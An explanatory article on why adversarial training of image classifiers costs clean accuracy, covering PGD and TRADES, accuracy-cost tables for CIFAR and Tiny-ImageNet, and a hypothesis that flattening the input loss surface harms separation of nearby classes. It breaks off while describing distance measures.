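# The accuracy cost of adversarial training on examples close to another class

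## What is adversarial training, and how much accuracy does it cost?

Adversarial training trains a classifier, usually one that labels images, on inputs altered, within a set limit, to raise its error as much as possible. A change too small for a person to see can make an ordinary neural network mislabel a photograph it had labeled correctly. A network trained on such changes withstands them far better, but it usually makes more mistakes on unaltered photographs. On standard image tests, accuracy on unaltered images often falls by between eight and twenty percentage points, and researchers still disagree about why.

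### Scores, loss and the decision boundary

A classifier takes an input $x$, such as the pixel values of an image, and computes a score (a "logit") for each class. It predicts the class with the highest score. Suppose a network gives a photograph of a cat a score of 6 for "cat", 4 for "dog" and less for everything else. The logit gap is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class, so here it is 2. If the photograph showed a dog and the scores were the same, the gap would be −2 and the prediction would be wrong.

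Training usually measures how wrong an answer is with the cross-entropy loss. This loss turns the scores $z$ into probabilities, $p_k = e^{z_k}/\sum_j e^{z_j}$, and takes the negative logarithm of the probability of the correct class $y$, so $L = -\log p_y$. With only two classes, the loss depends only on the logit gap $g$ and equals $L = \log(1+e^{-g})$. A gap of 2 gives a loss of 0.13, a gap of 0 gives 0.69, and a gap of −2 gives 2.13. Ordinary training adjusts the network's weights $\theta$ in many small steps that lower the average loss over the training examples.

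The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which two classes tie for the highest score. An input's margin is its distance to the nearest point on that boundary. Margin is easy to confuse with logit gap, which is a difference between scores. An input can have a large logit gap and a tiny margin if the scores change fast enough around it. This is roughly the case for an ordinary network, which makes confident predictions that small changes to the input can reverse.

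### Training on the worst allowed input

With no limit on the alteration, an attacker could replace the cat with a dog. Adversarial training therefore starts from a perturbation budget, ε, the largest alteration allowed under a chosen distance. The most common distance for images is the largest change to any single pixel value (the $\ell_\infty$ distance). Under this distance, a budget of 8/255 means that each colour value, on its scale from 0 to 255, may rise or fall by up to 8 levels, and all of them may change at once. Another common choice is the $\ell_2$ distance, which measures the straight-line length of the whole change.

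Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put the method in the form that most later work uses:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

The inner part searches for the change $\delta$, within the budget, that maximizes the loss on an example. The outer part searches for weights that minimize the average of this worst loss. If the true worst loss around an example is small, no allowed change can make the network misclassify it, even one found by an attack invented later.

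No formula gives the inner maximum for a neural network, so in practice an algorithm called projected gradient descent (PGD) approximates it. PGD begins at a random point within the budget around the original image. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, with the weights fixed, which gives the direction in which each pixel value would have to move to raise the loss. It then moves every value one fixed step α in that direction, and pulls back any value that has left the budget (the "projection"):

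$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\big)$$

If a pixel has a value of 100 and the budget is 8 levels, its altered value must stay between 92 and 108. A random start might put it at 103. Steps of 2 could then take it to 105, 107 and 109, which the projection cuts back to 108. If the gradient changes sign along the way, the value moves in the opposite direction. *Robust Alignment* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) uses ten such steps of 2/255 with a budget of 8/255, which is a common setting. After the last step, the network updates its weights using the altered image and the original label. With these extra steps, adversarial training typically takes more than ten times as long as normal training.

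PGD only approximates the worst perturbation within the budget. Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several test images. The runs ended in different places but at very similar losses, with no outliers, so they conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would do much better. This was reasonable, but the restarts could not rule out isolated worse points, and later attacks found some. The standard test today is AutoAttack, an ensemble of four attacks. On one of the networks that Wang and colleagues trained, accuracy was 51.8% under ten-step PGD and 46.7% under AutoAttack. Robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly under the strongest attack tried within the budget, is therefore always an upper estimate.

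### TRADES and the price of a steady answer

PGD training shows the network only the altered copy of each image. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, proposed a method, TRADES, that keeps the original as well. It rests on an identity:

$$\text{robust error} = \text{natural error} + \text{boundary error}$$

Natural error is the share of unaltered inputs that the model gets wrong. Boundary error is the share of inputs that it gets right but that lie within ε of its decision boundary, so some allowed alteration would change its answer. The network just mentioned classified 82.9% of unaltered images correctly, so its natural error is 17.1%. Its boundary error, as estimated with AutoAttack, is 36.2%, and its robust error, the sum of the two, is 53.3%. Most of its failures under attack are on images that it classifies correctly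 when they are unaltered.

TRADES gives each kind of error its own term:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\Big[L(f(x), y) + \beta \max_{\|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon} D\big(f(x), f(x')\big)\Big]$$

Here $f(x)$ is the network's output probabilities, and $D$ measures how far the output on the altered image is from the output on the original. The weight β (written as 1/λ in the original paper) sets how much clean accuracy training trades for more stable output. At β = 0 the formula is ordinary training. At very large β the second term dominates, and a network can bring that term to zero by returning the same output for every input, which makes it useless as a classifier. The true label appears only in the first term, so the second term also stabilizes wrong predictions.

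Zhang and colleagues measured the trade-off on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes such as cats, ships and trucks, using an 18-layer network called ResNet-18. As β rose from 0.1 to 1, clean accuracy (accuracy on unaltered test images) fell from 91.3% to 87.0%, while robust accuracy (accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack) rose from 26.5% to 44.7%. As β rose from 1 to 5, clean accuracy fell further to 81.7% and robust accuracy rose to 50.6%. Robust accuracy therefore rose by about four points for each point of clean accuracy lost over the first range, but by little more than one over the second. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, clean accuracy fell by only a quarter of a point as β rose from 0.1 to 5. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to MNIST being the easier task, which is plausible but doesn't explain what makes it easier.

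### The cost in current figures

The accuracy cost is how much lower a model's clean accuracy is after adversarial training than after normal training. Papers on adversarial training seldom report it, because they compare robust models with one another. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) gathered the missing figures for 186 robust models. The table compares some of its normally trained networks with the PGD-trained baselines of Wang and colleagues, who averaged three runs at a budget of 8/255 and measured robust accuracy with AutoAttack. CIFAR-100 resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes, and Tiny-ImageNet has 200. WideResNet-28-10 is a residual network like ResNet-18, but deeper and much wider.

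| Dataset | Network | Clean, normal training | Clean, PGD training | Accuracy cost (points) | Robust, PGD training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 93.0% | 82.9% | 10.1 | 46.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | WideResNet-28-10 | 96.0% | 87.5% | 8.5 | 51.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-18 | 72.9% | 56.6% | 16.4 | 25.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | WideResNet-28-10 | 80.8% | 60.0% | 20.8 | 27.3% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | ResNet-18 | – | 46.3% | – | 17.1% |

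These drops in accuracy are estimates, because part of each may come from other differences in how the networks were built, trained and selected. The normally trained networks come from other people's code and training schedules, and the 72.9% is for PreActResNet-18, a close variant of ResNet-18. Wang and colleagues also kept the version of the network from each run that did best under PGD, which may not be the one with the best clean accuracy.

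Two groups trained the same architecture on CIFAR-10 both normally and adversarially, and their results suggest that the table's CIFAR-10 figures are about right. Mądry and colleagues report that a wide network reached 95.2% accuracy with normal training and 87.3% with PGD training, a drop of 7.9 points. Zhang and colleagues report a drop of 9.8 points, from 95.3% to 85.5%.

The accuracy loss on CIFAR-100 is less certain. Bunzel's average is 17.5 points over 38 models, but most of them are compared with a related architecture. For the ten models with an exact match, the average is 14.0 points. The choice of comparison hardly changes the CIFAR-10 average, which is 7.6 points overall and 7.9 for exact matches. Even the lower CIFAR-100 average is well above both.

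Bunzel does not cover Tiny-ImageNet. Wang and colleagues did not train an ordinary network on it, but their results suggest a minimum for the accuracy loss. The same ResNet-18, adversarially trained under a milder $\ell_2$ budget of about 0.5, reaches 59.4% clean accuracy on Tiny-ImageNet. Normal training almost always does at least as well as that. If it does here, training with the 8/255 budget lowers clean accuracy by at least 13 points.

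Which dataset loses more accuracy also depends on whether the loss is measured in percentage points or as a ratio of error rates. Adversarial training raises the ResNet-18's error rate from 7.0% to 17.1% on CIFAR-10 and from 27.1% to 43.4% on CIFAR-100. The increase is larger on CIFAR-100 in percentage points (16.3 versus 10.1), but larger on CIFAR-10 as a ratio (2.4 times versus 1.6 times). Any claim that crowded classes lose the most accuracy therefore depends on the measure used, which needs to be stated.

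The accuracy loss also depends on the budget. Bunzel's average loss is 3.5 points for CIFAR-10 models trained under the milder $\ell_2$ budget. It is 8.5 points for ImageNet, which has a thousand classes, but at half the usual pixel budget, so that figure is not directly comparable with the CIFAR ones.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PRBench*, trained 229 models on seven datasets, some normally and some by several adversarial methods, and found that the adversarial methods improved robustness but reduced clean accuracy. According to Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *New Paradigm of Adversarial Training*, methods that use no extra data still typically lost more than ten points of clean accuracy, while the best robust accuracy had risen by only about one point a year since 2018. Larger networks and better methods do reduce this loss, and the most robust CIFAR-10 model in Bunzel's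 collection has a clean accuracy of 93.6%.

### Three meanings of "close to another class"

This loss of accuracy is often attributed to examples close to another class. "Close to another class" has at least three meanings, and evidence about one is often treated as evidence about another.

An example may be close to another class in pixels, meaning that an example of that class lies a short distance away, measured by the same distance that defines the perturbation budget. It may be close to a particular model's decision boundary, in which case it has a small margin and is a boundary example for that model, though it may not be one for another model. Or it may be close in meaning, as a cat is closer to a dog than to a truck.

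A photograph of a horse and one of a truck, both taken at night, can be so dark that no pixel value in either exceeds 8 out of 255. The two images then lie within 8/255 of each other, even though their subjects are very different. In the extreme case, Mądry and colleagues point out, an attacker who can change each pixel value by more than half its range can turn any image into the same uniform grey. Conversely, a cat on a dark sofa and a dog on a bright lawn are close in meaning but very far apart in pixel values, mostly because of their backgrounds.

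Closeness to the boundary is different from both. In the 2026 paper, Wang and colleagues count a correctly classified image as a boundary example if a change of 0.8/255, a tenth of the usual budget, is enough to flip the network's answer. They also cite earlier measurements in which images of different classes in the common datasets were usually more than 2ε apart. A boundary example can therefore have no image of another class near it, and be close to the boundary only because this network happened to learn a boundary there.

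A fourth usage, closeness in learned features, refers to the distance between the internal representations that a network computes for two inputs. This kind of closeness is often somewhere between similarity in pixels and similarity in meaning, and it depends on the network.

Adversarial training trains a network to give the same answer throughout a small box of pixel values around each training image. It affects images that are close in some other sense only indirectly, through the network. Closeness in pixels, at least, can make a loss of accuracy unavoidable. Zhang and colleagues give an example in which a line is divided into strips of width ε with alternating labels. A classifier that follows the strips makes no natural errors, but its robust error is 100% because every point can be moved into a neighbouring strip. A classifier that always gives the same answer has a natural error and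 a robust error of 50%. If the 2ε measurements are right, the common image datasets are not like this, so closeness in pixels does not fully explain the accuracy lost on them.

### The hypothesis and its links

One possible explanation for the accuracy cost is that adversarial training flattens the input loss surface around each example. This surface is the loss as a function of the input, with the weights fixed. The network's outputs would then change only slowly as the input changes, making it harder for it to give different answers to inputs that are close together. This explanation holds only if three things are true.

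Adversarial training has to flatten the loss surface around each image. Early restart experiments by Mądry and colleagues gave direct evidence of this flattening. The highest loss PGD found around an image was much smaller for adversarially trained networks than for normally trained ones.

The flattening then has to shrink the logit gaps of examples close to another class more than those of other examples. Shrinking all scores by the same factor would not be enough, because it would not change any of the model's answers.

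The smaller gaps must also cause errors, which happens only if the gap falls below zero on some unaltered test images. A gap that falls from 6 to 2 still gives the right label.

Each link has some evidence, but no published study appears to test all three in the same networks, so the full explanation remains a hypothesis. There is also a similar-sounding rival explanation, which Wang and colleagues call widely recognised in both the 2024 and the 2026 papers. It holds that requiring a constant answer around every training image makes the decision boundary more complicated, and that a complicated boundary generalises badly to new images. This explanation concerns the shape of the boundary, while flattening concerns how fast the scores change on either side of it. A network could have a complicated boundary without flattened scores, or the reverse, and clean accuracy alone would not show which.

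## How could a flatter loss surface make nearby classes harder to separate?

Adversarial training penalizes steep loss surfaces. If the loss rises quickly as the pixels change, an attacker can raise it a lot within the perturbation budget, so a network can lower its worst-case loss by making the surface flatter. But inputs of different classes need different scores, and when two such inputs are close together, the scores have to change quickly between them. In simple cases, this conflict lowers the network's confidence well before it causes any errors. Errors also require another condition, such as perturbation ranges that overlap or one class that outnumbers the other.

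### Why training on the worst input penalises steepness

Suppose an attacker changes an image $x$ by a small amount $\delta$. To first order, the loss becomes

$$L(x+\delta) \approx L(x) + \sum_i \frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i}\,\delta_i$$

where each derivative is the rate at which the loss changes with one pixel value. If no value may change by more than ε, the attacker does best by moving every value the full ε in whichever direction raises the loss, so $\delta_i = \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\partial L/\partial x_i)$. Every term in the sum is then positive:

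$$\max_{|\delta_i|\le\varepsilon} L(x+\delta) \approx L(x) + \varepsilon \sum_i \left|\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i}\right|$$

*Improved Adversarial Training Through Adaptive Instance-wise Loss Smoothing* (Li and Spratling, 2023) uses this result to explain why adversarial training flattens the input loss surface. Minimizing the worst loss is roughly the same as minimizing the ordinary loss plus a penalty on its slope. The penalty can be large even if no single pixel matters much, because it adds up the effects of all of them. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so if the average absolute derivative is only 0.01, the sum is 30.7. Multiplying by the usual budget of 8/255, on a scale from 0 to 1, gives a penalty of 0.96, which would raise a loss of 0.13 to 1.09.

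The approximation is poor for ordinary networks and much better for adversarially trained ones. In *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018) attacked a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 4/255. A one-step attack that makes the move described above left the normally trained network with 38.0% accuracy, while 20 steps of PGD left it with 0.2%. The slope at the original image was therefore a poor guide to how high the loss could rise nearby. After further training on adversarial images, the same network had 61.0% accuracy under the one-step attack and 56.9% under PGD.

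The penalty applies to the slope of the loss, but the hypothesis requires the slope of the scores to fall. With two classes, the slope of the loss equals the slope of the logit gap multiplied by $1-p_y$, the probability that the network gives to the wrong class. A network can shrink $1-p_y$ by becoming more confident in the correct class while its scores stay as steep as before. A flat loss around an image is therefore weak evidence that the scores are flat there.

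### How steep the scores have to be

Let $s(x)$ be the score for class B minus the score for class A, and take one input from each class, a distance $D$ apart. If both have a logit gap of $m$, then $s$ is $-m$ at the first and $m$ at the second. It rises by $2m$ over a distance $D$, so somewhere between them its slope must be at least

$$\frac{2m}{D}$$

This holds for any differentiable score. When $D$ is the largest change to any pixel, the slope is the sum of the absolute values of the derivatives of $s$, the same kind of sum as in the penalty.

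A gap of 2.97 gives a logistic loss of 0.05. To reach that gap at both points, the score needs a slope of at least 5.9 if they are 1 apart and 23.8 if they are 0.25 apart. If the slope is limited to 10, the distant pair can keep its gap of 2.97, but the nearby pair's gap can be at most 1.25. At that gap, the nearby pair's loss rises from 0.05 to 0.25, and the probability of the correct class falls from 95% to 78%. So a limit on slope reduces the gaps of close inter-class examples more than those of others, as the hypothesis requires.

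However, flattening alone lowers the network's confidence before it lowers its accuracy. The network still classifies both points correctly because the score has the right sign at each, and this would remain true with a limit of 1 or 0.1.

It is also unclear where the limit would come from. Adversarial training does not impose one on this pair if the budget is small. At ε = 0.05, a straight-line score with a slope of 23.8 has a worst-case loss of 0.16 at each point, and one with a slope of 10 has a worst-case loss of 0.39. The steeper score is more robust because the points are too far apart for the attacker to reach the boundary. If the score also had to stay constant within ε of each point, it would have to rise entirely in the remaining space, with a slope of at least $2m/(D-2\varepsilon)$, or 39.6 here. So a robust classifier can need steeper scores between the classes than an ordinary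 one. Any limit would have to come from what a network of a given size can represent or learn from its data.

### A case in which accuracy does fall

If class A, with 75% of the data, is at 0 on a line and class B, with the other 25%, is at 0.25, ordinary training separates them easily. But if an attacker can move each input by up to ε = 0.15, class A can end up anywhere from −0.15 to 0.15 and class B anywhere from 0.10 to 0.40, so the ranges overlap.

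Consider a linear score $s(x) = b + kx$, where a positive value means B. If $k$ is positive, the attacker moves A up to 0.15 and B down to 0.10, and the average worst loss is

$$0.75\,\log\!\big(1+e^{\,b+0.15k}\big) + 0.25\,\log\!\big(1+e^{-(b+0.10k)}\big)$$

After the attack, A lies to the right of B. If the score rises from left to right, the altered A therefore scores higher for class B than the altered B does, and a steeper slope widens the gap. A falling score does even worse. The best slope is zero, and the loss is then lowest when the constant $b$ matches the class proportions, at $b = \ln(1/3) \approx -1.10$. The classifier then labels every input A, so it gets B wrong even without an attack, and clean accuracy falls from 100% to 75%.

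If class B sits at 0.4 instead, its range runs from 0.25 to 0.55 and no longer touches A's. The worst positions are now 0.15 for A and 0.25 for B, which are in the right order, so a positive slope lowers the loss, and the loss keeps falling as the slope grows, as in ordinary logistic regression on separable data. The change happens when the classes are 2ε apart, which is 0.30 here.

In *On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training* (2020), Liu, Salzmann and colleagues prove that, with three or more classes and a large enough perturbation budget, no linear classifier has a lower adversarial loss than a constant classifier, which gives every input the same scores. The proof does not apply to deep networks, because their loss is not convex in the weights, but some of the deep networks they trained also ended up as constant classifiers. This usually happens when a narrow network is trained with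 a large budget and every unit in some layer outputs zero for all the training inputs.

In the line example, overlap prevents a classifier from being robust on both classes, but it can still classify both unaltered points correctly. A boundary at 0.2 does this and also protects A from every allowed change. Its robust accuracy would be 75%, the same as the constant classifier's, but training favors the constant classifier because the logistic loss also depends on how wrong an answer is. A linear score with a slope of 10 that crosses zero at 0.2 has an average worst-case loss of 0.68, compared with 0.56 for the constant classifier.

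A nonlinear score can classify the unaltered B correctly. It can stay at −1.10 up to 0.15 and then rise above zero before 0.25, which requires a slope of at least 11 between those points. The adversarial loss is still 0.56, because the attacker can still move B back into the overlap. Since this loss is the same for the nonlinear score and the constant one, clean accuracy depends on which of them the network learns. A method such as TRADES, which also includes the loss on the unaltered input, would favour the nonlinear score.

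A limit on slope can cause the same kind of error without an attacker, provided that one class outnumbers the other. With the same 75:25 split, the best ordinary linear score whose slope may not exceed $k$ gets B wrong whenever $kD$ is less than $\ln 5$, or about 1.61. This happens when the limit is below 6.4 at a distance of 0.25, and below 1.6 at a distance of 1. This is the simplest working form of the hypothesis, since a limit between those two values causes errors on the nearby class but not on the distant one. With equal numbers in each class, the effect disappears however low the limit. The classes in CIFAR-10 are equal in size, so the imbalance there would have to be local, as when one unusual cat lies among many dogs.

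If the 2ε measurements are right, overlap is probably rare in the common image datasets. The line example shows how adversarial training can lose accuracy, but something closer to the second mechanism, a limit on slope combined with local imbalance, would then have to cause most of the loss on real images.

### What happens when researchers smooth the input surface directly

If adversarial training lowers accuracy by flattening the loss surface, then flattening it by other means should lower accuracy too. Two early methods in effect test this, although the research behind them was about robustness rather than the loss of accuracy.

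Both deal with curvature, the rate at which the slope itself changes. A tilted plane is steep but has no curvature, so a surface can be "flat" in one sense and not in the other. Curvature matters to an attacker because it makes the loss rise faster than the slope at the starting point would suggest. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues express this as a bound on the smallest change, in straight-line length, that flips the answer. Using a quadratic approximation of the loss, they show that it is at least

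$$\frac{c}{\|g\|} - 2\nu\frac{c^2}{\|g\|^3}$$

where $c$ is how far the loss has to rise before the answer flips, $g$ is the gradient and $\nu$ is the largest curvature. For a given $c$ and $g$, more curvature allows a closer decision boundary.

They also measured curvature around 100 random test images and found that further training on adversarial images reduced it sharply on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (2024) reports that adversarial training reduced a normalized measure of curvature more than a thousandfold relative to normal training. Penalizing the size of the input gradient directly had about the same effect, leaving slightly less curvature than adversarial training.

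Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues then tried to reproduce the effect without adversarial training, to test whether low curvature makes a network robust. Their method, curvature regularization (CURE), penalises the squared difference between the gradient at an image and the gradient a short step away in the direction that raises the loss. They applied it to normally trained networks for 20 passes through the data. The table gives their results, with robust accuracy measured under PGD at a budget of 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 12/255 for SVHN. The adversarial-training figures come from other groups' papers.

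| Dataset and network | Clean, normal training | Clean, CURE | Clean, adversarial training | Robust, CURE | Robust, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 94.9% | 81.2% | 79.4% | 36.3% | 43.7% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 | 94.6% | 83.1% | 87.3% | 41.4% | 45.8% |
| SVHN, ResNet-18 | 96.3% | 91.1% | 93% | 28.4% | 33% |

CURE lowered clean accuracy by 13.7, 11.5 and 5.2 points, although the networks were never trained to classify adversarial images. This is some of the better evidence that smoothing itself lowers clean accuracy. But in the last two rows, CURE lowered clean accuracy more than adversarial training did and improved robustness less, so the amount of smoothing cannot be the only factor. No one checked whether the new errors fell on images close to another class.

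The other method, local linearization, comes from Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*. They measure how far the loss departs from a straight-line prediction anywhere within the budget:

$$\gamma(\varepsilon,x) = \max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\big|L(x+\delta) - L(x) - \delta^{T}\nabla_x L(x)\big|$$

An allowed change to the input can alter the loss by at most γ plus the change that the gradient predicts. Their training method penalises both γ and the predicted change, so it penalises slope as well as curvature, unlike CURE, which penalises only curvature.

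Qin and colleagues trained a wide 40-layer network on CIFAR-10 with perturbations of up to 8/255. Local linearization reached 86.3% clean accuracy and 52.8% robust accuracy, compared with 85.3% and 49.8% for adversarial training and 84.5% and 45.5% for their own version of CURE. The advantage over adversarial training was larger on ImageNet at 4/255, where local linearization reached 72.7% clean accuracy and 47.0% robust accuracy, compared with 69.2% and 39.7%. Explicit smoothing therefore does not have to reduce clean accuracy more than adversarial training does. How much it reduced clean accuracy relative to normal training is unclear, because Qin and colleagues do not report results for normally trained versions of these networks.

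With a budget of 16/255 on ImageNet, the clean accuracy of a network trained with local linearization fell to 51.2%, and its robust accuracy was only 6.1%. An adversarially trained network from an earlier paper kept 64.1% clean accuracy with about the same robustness. Qin and colleagues found that the altered images seemed to contain parts of objects from other classes. This is consistent with the line example, in which accuracy collapses once the budget is large enough to move examples of one class into another, but they did not measure distances between classes.

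Both methods held up fairly well in later tests. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*, applied AutoAttack to 49 published networks, and the robust accuracy of 13 of them fell by more than ten points. The two CURE networks lost about three points each, from 41.4% to 38.5% and from 36.3% to 33.7%. The local linearization network lost nothing (52.81% before, 52.84% after), so its smoothness did more than block the attacks that Qin and colleagues had used.

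The result that is hardest to reconcile with the hypothesis also comes from Qin and colleagues, who trained a WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10 with different numbers of PGD steps. With one or two steps, γ was around 10, which is very large for a loss, and robust accuracy was zero. With four or more steps, γ was around 0.1 and robust accuracy was about 46%. If flatness reduced accuracy, the networks with large γ should have had higher clean accuracy. Instead, they reached 84.4% and 83.7%, compared with 86.8% to 87.7% for the networks with small γ. Normal training of this kind of network gives around 95%, so training on weak attacks lowered accuracy by more than ten points without producing a flat surface. Single-step training may distort a network in other ways, but a large drop in accuracy is still not by itself a sign of flattening.

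Flattening is also uneven. The penalty applies to the sum over all training images, so a network can reduce it even if the loss becomes steeper around some images, as long as it becomes flatter around enough others. Li and Spratling tracked how much an attack raised the loss on each CIFAR-10 training image during adversarial training. The average loss under attack fell throughout, but the average rise for the most vulnerable tenth of images grew. For the least vulnerable tenth, the average rise fell below zero, meaning the attack slightly lowered the loss, and some images kept their label under changes about 30 times the budget.

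The second link in the hypothesis is that flattening shrinks the gaps of close inter-class examples most. If the images around which the loss surface stays steep are the ones near another class, training may be sparing those examples, contrary to the hypothesis. Li and Spratling did not sort their images by distance to another class, so their data don't show whether this happens.

### The weight loss surface is a different surface

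Most papers about "flatness" in neural networks study the weight loss surface, which shows how the loss changes when the weights change and the data stay fixed. A network with a flat weight surface performs about as well after a small change to its weights. Flatness of this kind does not directly show whether the network's scores separate two neighbouring images.

Flatness of the loss in the weights is easy to confuse with flatness in the inputs. Walter, Adilova and colleagues (2025) point out in *When Flatness Does (Not) Guarantee Adversarial Robustness* that, in a linear model, a small change to an input has the same effect on the score as some small change to the weights. The correspondence is much looser in a deep network. They show that a loss surface that is flat in the last layer's weights guarantees stable loss only in a limited region around each input.

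Adversarial training flattens the loss surface over inputs but mostly sharpens it over weights. Liu and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with budgets from 0 to 8/255 and found that the 20 largest estimated curvatures of the weight surface all grew with the budget. Yamada, Kanai and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Training Makes Weight Loss Landscape Sharper in Logistic Regression*, found the same trend in ResNet-18 with budgets up to 16/255. In their logistic regression experiment on two kinds of handwritten digit, sharpness grew almost in proportion to the budget, while training on random noise of the same size had hardly any effect. They also cite an earlier experiment by Prabhu and colleagues that found sharper weight surfaces after adversarial training.

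Yamada and colleagues also offer a proof for logistic regression, but it relies on the strong assumption that the gradient vanishes at each training example separately. In their equations, this happens when the perturbation is exactly as long as the image vector, which would let an attacker erase the image. The experiments are therefore better evidence than the proof.

Sharpness is also hard to measure. Stutz, Hein and Schiele, in *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima* (2021), rescaled the weights of an adversarially trained network without changing its robustness. The largest curvature of its weight surface fell from 1,990 to 505 in one version and rose to 7,936 in another. Raw curvatures such as those of Liu and colleagues could therefore reflect the size of the weights as well as the shape of the surface. Yamada and colleagues reduce this problem by scaling each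 change to the size of the weights it affects. Comparisons with normal training are also limited because they usually compare the surfaces of two different functions, the adversarial loss and the ordinary loss.

The weight surface seems to matter for robust overfitting, in which robust accuracy keeps rising on the training images but falls on new ones. In *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* (2020), Wu, Xia and Wang followed a ResNet-18 variant through 200 passes over CIFAR-10. By the end, its robust accuracy was 84% on the training images and 43% on the test images. The weight surface stayed quite flat until test robustness peaked at the 103rd pass, then became sharper as the gap between training and test robustness grew.

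Their remedy, adversarial weight perturbation, searches for the small changes to the input and the weights that most increase the loss, then trains the network to keep the loss low under both. The change to each layer is limited to about 1% of the size of its weights. Stutz and colleagues found that this method reduced robust error from 62.8% to 54.3%. However, stopping ordinary adversarial training early reduced it to 54.6%, and when both methods were stopped early, the advantage of weight perturbation shrank to one percentage point.

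Across many variants of adversarial training, sharpness under random weight changes had a correlation of 0.85 with the loss on adversarial test images. For sharpness under worst-case weight changes, the correlation was 0.54. Of the variants listed, plain adversarial training had the sharpest surface under worst-case changes. These correlations concern robustness to attack, though, and a flat loss surface could accompany good robust accuracy whether clean accuracy rises or falls.

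There is even reason to expect one surface to become sharper as the other becomes flatter. For the last layer, Walter and colleagues derive a formula in which sharpness is the product of the squared size of the weights, the squared size of the features and the sum of $p_j(1-p_j)$ over the classes. The last factor is small when the network is confident. In the earlier example, the slope limit cut the gap of the nearby pair from 2.97 to 1.25. If the weights and features stay the same size, this makes the weight surface almost four times as sharp at those points. A network can therefore look sharper by this measure when its scores become flatter and less confident. It can also look very flat when it is confidently wrong, and Walter and colleagues find that adversarial examples often end up in such flat regions.

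Weight sharpness is also a poor guide to clean accuracy. *On the Escaping Efficiency of Distributed Adversarial Training Algorithms* (Cao, Yuan and Sayed, 2025) compares adversarial training of one shared model with methods in which several linked models train on their own data and exchange weights. With large budgets, the linked models sometimes had sharper weight surfaces but higher clean and robust accuracy. Cao and colleagues attribute this to the shared model's higher training loss when it trained on large batches.

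## How can the effect be measured?

If the hypothesis is right, adversarial training reduces accuracy more on images close to another class than on other images. To check this, an experimenter can sort the test images by closeness, train networks with and without adversarial inputs, and compare which images each network gets wrong. The measure of closeness should not depend on the networks being compared. Images near another class are usually harder to classify even without adversarial training, so the analysis also has to account for that difference.

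### Distance to the nearest example of another class

For a test image $x$ with label $y$, the most direct measure is the distance to the nearest training image with a different label:

$$d(x) = \min_{(x',y'):\; y'\neq y} \|x-x'\|_\infty$$

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, use exact search to find the distance from each test image to the nearest training image of another class. For CIFAR-10, with 10,000 test images and 50,000 training images, this requires comparing 450 million pairs of images from different classes.

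The smallest distance measured between classes depends on the size of the dataset, because adding an image can reduce it but never increase it. In *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020) searched 10,000 CIFAR-10 images and found a smallest distance of 0.27 on a scale from 0 to 1. Yang and colleagues searched 50,000 and found 0.21.

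A more serious problem appears in a control experiment in which Yang and colleagues gave the CIFAR-10 images random labels and repeated their search. The smallest distance from a test image to a training image with another label fell from 0.220 to 0.098, but the average barely changed (0.479 with the real labels, 0.475 with random ones). So for a typical image, the nearest image of another class is about as far away as the nearest image of any class. Sorting by $d(x)$ would probably put images that are close to everything first, such as dim or low-contrast ones. Dividing $d(x)$ by the distance to the nearest image of the same class would partly correct for this.

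*On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions* (2019) reports that robust accuracy tends to rise with the distance between classes. But it also describes altered versions of MNIST that have the same distance between classes and different robust accuracy, so equal distances don't guarantee equal difficulty.

Distances in learned features depend less on backgrounds and brightness. If $h(x)$ is the list of numbers that a network computes for an image just before its final scores, the measure becomes

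$$d_h(x) = \min_{(x',y'):\; y'\neq y} \left\| \frac{h(x)}{\|h(x)\|_2} - \frac{h(x')}{\|h(x')\|_2} \right\|_2$$

In *Do we train on test data?*, Barz and Denzler (2019) used nearly the same procedure to look for duplicate images in CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They trained a small network on the training images, took the features from its last pooling layer, scaled each feature vector to length one and found the nearest training image for each test image. They searched all classes, so measuring closeness to another class only requires leaving out training images with the same label as the test image.

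The drawback of measuring distance in a network's feature space is that the network's mistakes affect the result. If it has never learned to tell wolves from huskies, it will place them close together whether or not another network would. Its features also separate the training images unusually well, because it has already learned their labels. The features must also come from a network that takes no further part in the experiment, because distances that training has changed cannot be used as a fixed measure of that training's effect. *Nearest Neighbor Projection Removal Adversarial Training* (Singh, 2025), for example, uses the nearest neighbors from other classes during training to push the classes apart in feature space. This may produce a better classifier, but it also changes the distances.

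### Distance between class centers

Some comparisons concern whole classes, such as cats and dogs, and for these the usual measure is the distance between the average features of each class:

$$\mu_c = \frac{1}{n_c}\sum_{i:\,y_i=c} h(x_i), \qquad D(a,b) = \|\mu_a-\mu_b\|_2$$

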